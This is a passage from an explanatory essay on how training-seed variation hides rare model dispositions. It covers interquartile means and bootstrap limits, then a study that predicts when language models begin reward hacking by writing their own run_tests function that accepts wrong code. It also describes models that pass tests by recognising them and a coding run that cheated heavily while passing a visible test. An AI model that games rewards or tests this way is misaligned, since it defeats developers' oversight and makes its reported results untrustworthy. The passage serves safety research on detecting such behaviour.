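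Some methods that work well for scores hide rare dispositions. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of results and averages the rest, so that a few extreme results don't dominate a comparison. Applied to one preference across 512 maze agents, it would discard 256 of them, including any outlier like Agent-439. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the available runs. If none of ten runs shows a disposition, no resample will either, so the interval for its rate is 0% to 0%, even though the exact upper bound is 26%.

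Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. This works better for dispositions. For the recipe that produces cheaters half the time, the plot would stay flat at 50% between the two extremes, showing that there are two groups.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a small example from imitation training. They fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, so the average of 73.8 is more than two points from each score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret the low score as a failure that occurs in roughly one run in three. That is plausible, but one failure in three runs is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 91%.

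All three models reasoned in Greek, so in this case the behavior varied less between runs than accuracy did. With only three runs, however, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound).

### SimHack

Ideally, a developer could learn about a training recipe without running it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when a language model would start hacking its reward. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half the sampled answers were hacks. In their main experiment, they told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests would check its program, but didn't show it the function. The model could earn full reward by solving the problem or by writing its own run_tests that accepted a wrong solution.

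SimHack does not simulate the network. For each training problem, it keeps the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct answer, a hack, or anything else. It then repeats these steps:

1. Select the problems that the recipe schedules next.
2. Draw answers at random from the current probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities for all problems, since rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others.

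Deng and colleagues fitted the update rule to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights. They then predicted the results of training a model with 4 billion weights using eight different recipes. They simulated each recipe 100 times and compared the simulations with ten real runs. The recipes used the same reward rule but differed in the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem or the learning rate.

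| Method | Error in median onset | Error for early onsets | Rank correlation between recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the recipe | 23.5% | 8.3% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 7.9% | 0.85 |

To get these figures, they repeatedly split the ten real runs in half, using one half to check the predictions and the other as the competing method in the first row. The 23.5% therefore also measures seed variation, because it is the typical gap between the median onsets of two groups of five runs that used the same recipe. For one recipe, the gap was 45%.

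This variation also limits how accurate any prediction can appear. If typical onset were measured by an average instead of a median, a prediction that exactly matched the average of all ten runs would still differ from the average of each half by half the gap between them, or about 12%. SimHack's error is about that size, so its prediction of the typical onset may be as accurate as ten runs can verify.

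SimHack gives a distribution of onsets, but it can't predict when a particular seed will start to hack, and it doesn't reduce the variation itself. Deng and colleagues plot the spread of real onsets without reporting a standard deviation. The error for early onsets is the error in estimating the step by which a fifth of runs have passed the threshold, which matters to a developer who wants to stop training in time. On this measure, SimHack was hardly better than five real runs on average, and it was worse on three of the eight recipes.

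SimHack is still useful for choosing between training recipes. Fitting it took about 133 GPU-hours of training, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Deng and colleagues used it to pick four problem orders, which in real training delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. But it needs earlier runs on the same set of problems and a detector for the hack, so it can't predict a hack that nobody has seen. It also predicts only hacking during training, not how the model will behave elsewhere.

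### When there is only one large run

A developer who can do only one large run can still test the resulting model. If the tests reliably detect a disposition, its rate across other runs no longer matters, because the tests show whether this model has it. But the developer has to know what to test. The maze agents behaved nearly the same way when the line was red and differed when it was green, so testing them only with red lines would have missed most of the difference.

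Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a finding about a model's behavior may not hold after retraining with another seed. They consider it infeasible to repeat experiments like theirs on the largest models. Safety tests of one model therefore can't show that a retrained version is safe, even if the training recipe is the same.

Repeating only the last stage of training, starting from the same pretrained model, takes less compute than repeating the whole run. It shows how much the outcome depends on that stage's seed, but not how much it depends on the pretraining seed.

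Smaller models also take less compute to train, but their dispositions may not carry over to larger ones. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add and tested whether the skill extended to longer problems. At many model sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. With only one seed per size, performance could appear to improve smoothly or jump suddenly as models grew, depending on the seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are more likely to end up in the successful group.

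The same could happen with a disposition that depends on a capability, such as recognizing a test. Suppose it appears in 1% of small runs and 60% of large ones. Ten small runs would have a 90% chance of never showing it. SimHack's success in going from 0.6 to 4 billion weights suggests that some training dynamics carry over, though both models are far smaller than the largest ones. An algorithm that makes runs more alike, as QED did for simulated cheetahs, would make each run more informative about the next at the same size.

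A developer who can afford several full runs can test all the models and keep one that passes. Let q be the share of runs with a bad disposition, a the chance that a bad model passes the tests and b the chance that a good one does. The probability that a model that passed is bad is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The table uses q = 20%.

| Bad models that pass | Good models that pass | Chance that the chosen model is bad |
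|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% |

Choosing a model that passes a set of tests helps only if bad models pass less often than good ones. If both pass equally often, choosing from a hundred models is no safer than training one. If bad models pass more often, for example because they detect the tests and good models don't, selection makes choosing a bad model more likely.

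Henderson and colleagues noted that papers often reported only the best few of several runs, which can misrepresent an algorithm. Selecting by score can also favor the wrong disposition. Among the ten coding runs with a cheating penalty, a developer who selected by the visible test would have chosen seed 7, which passed that test most often but cheated the most and completely solved only four of 60 problems.
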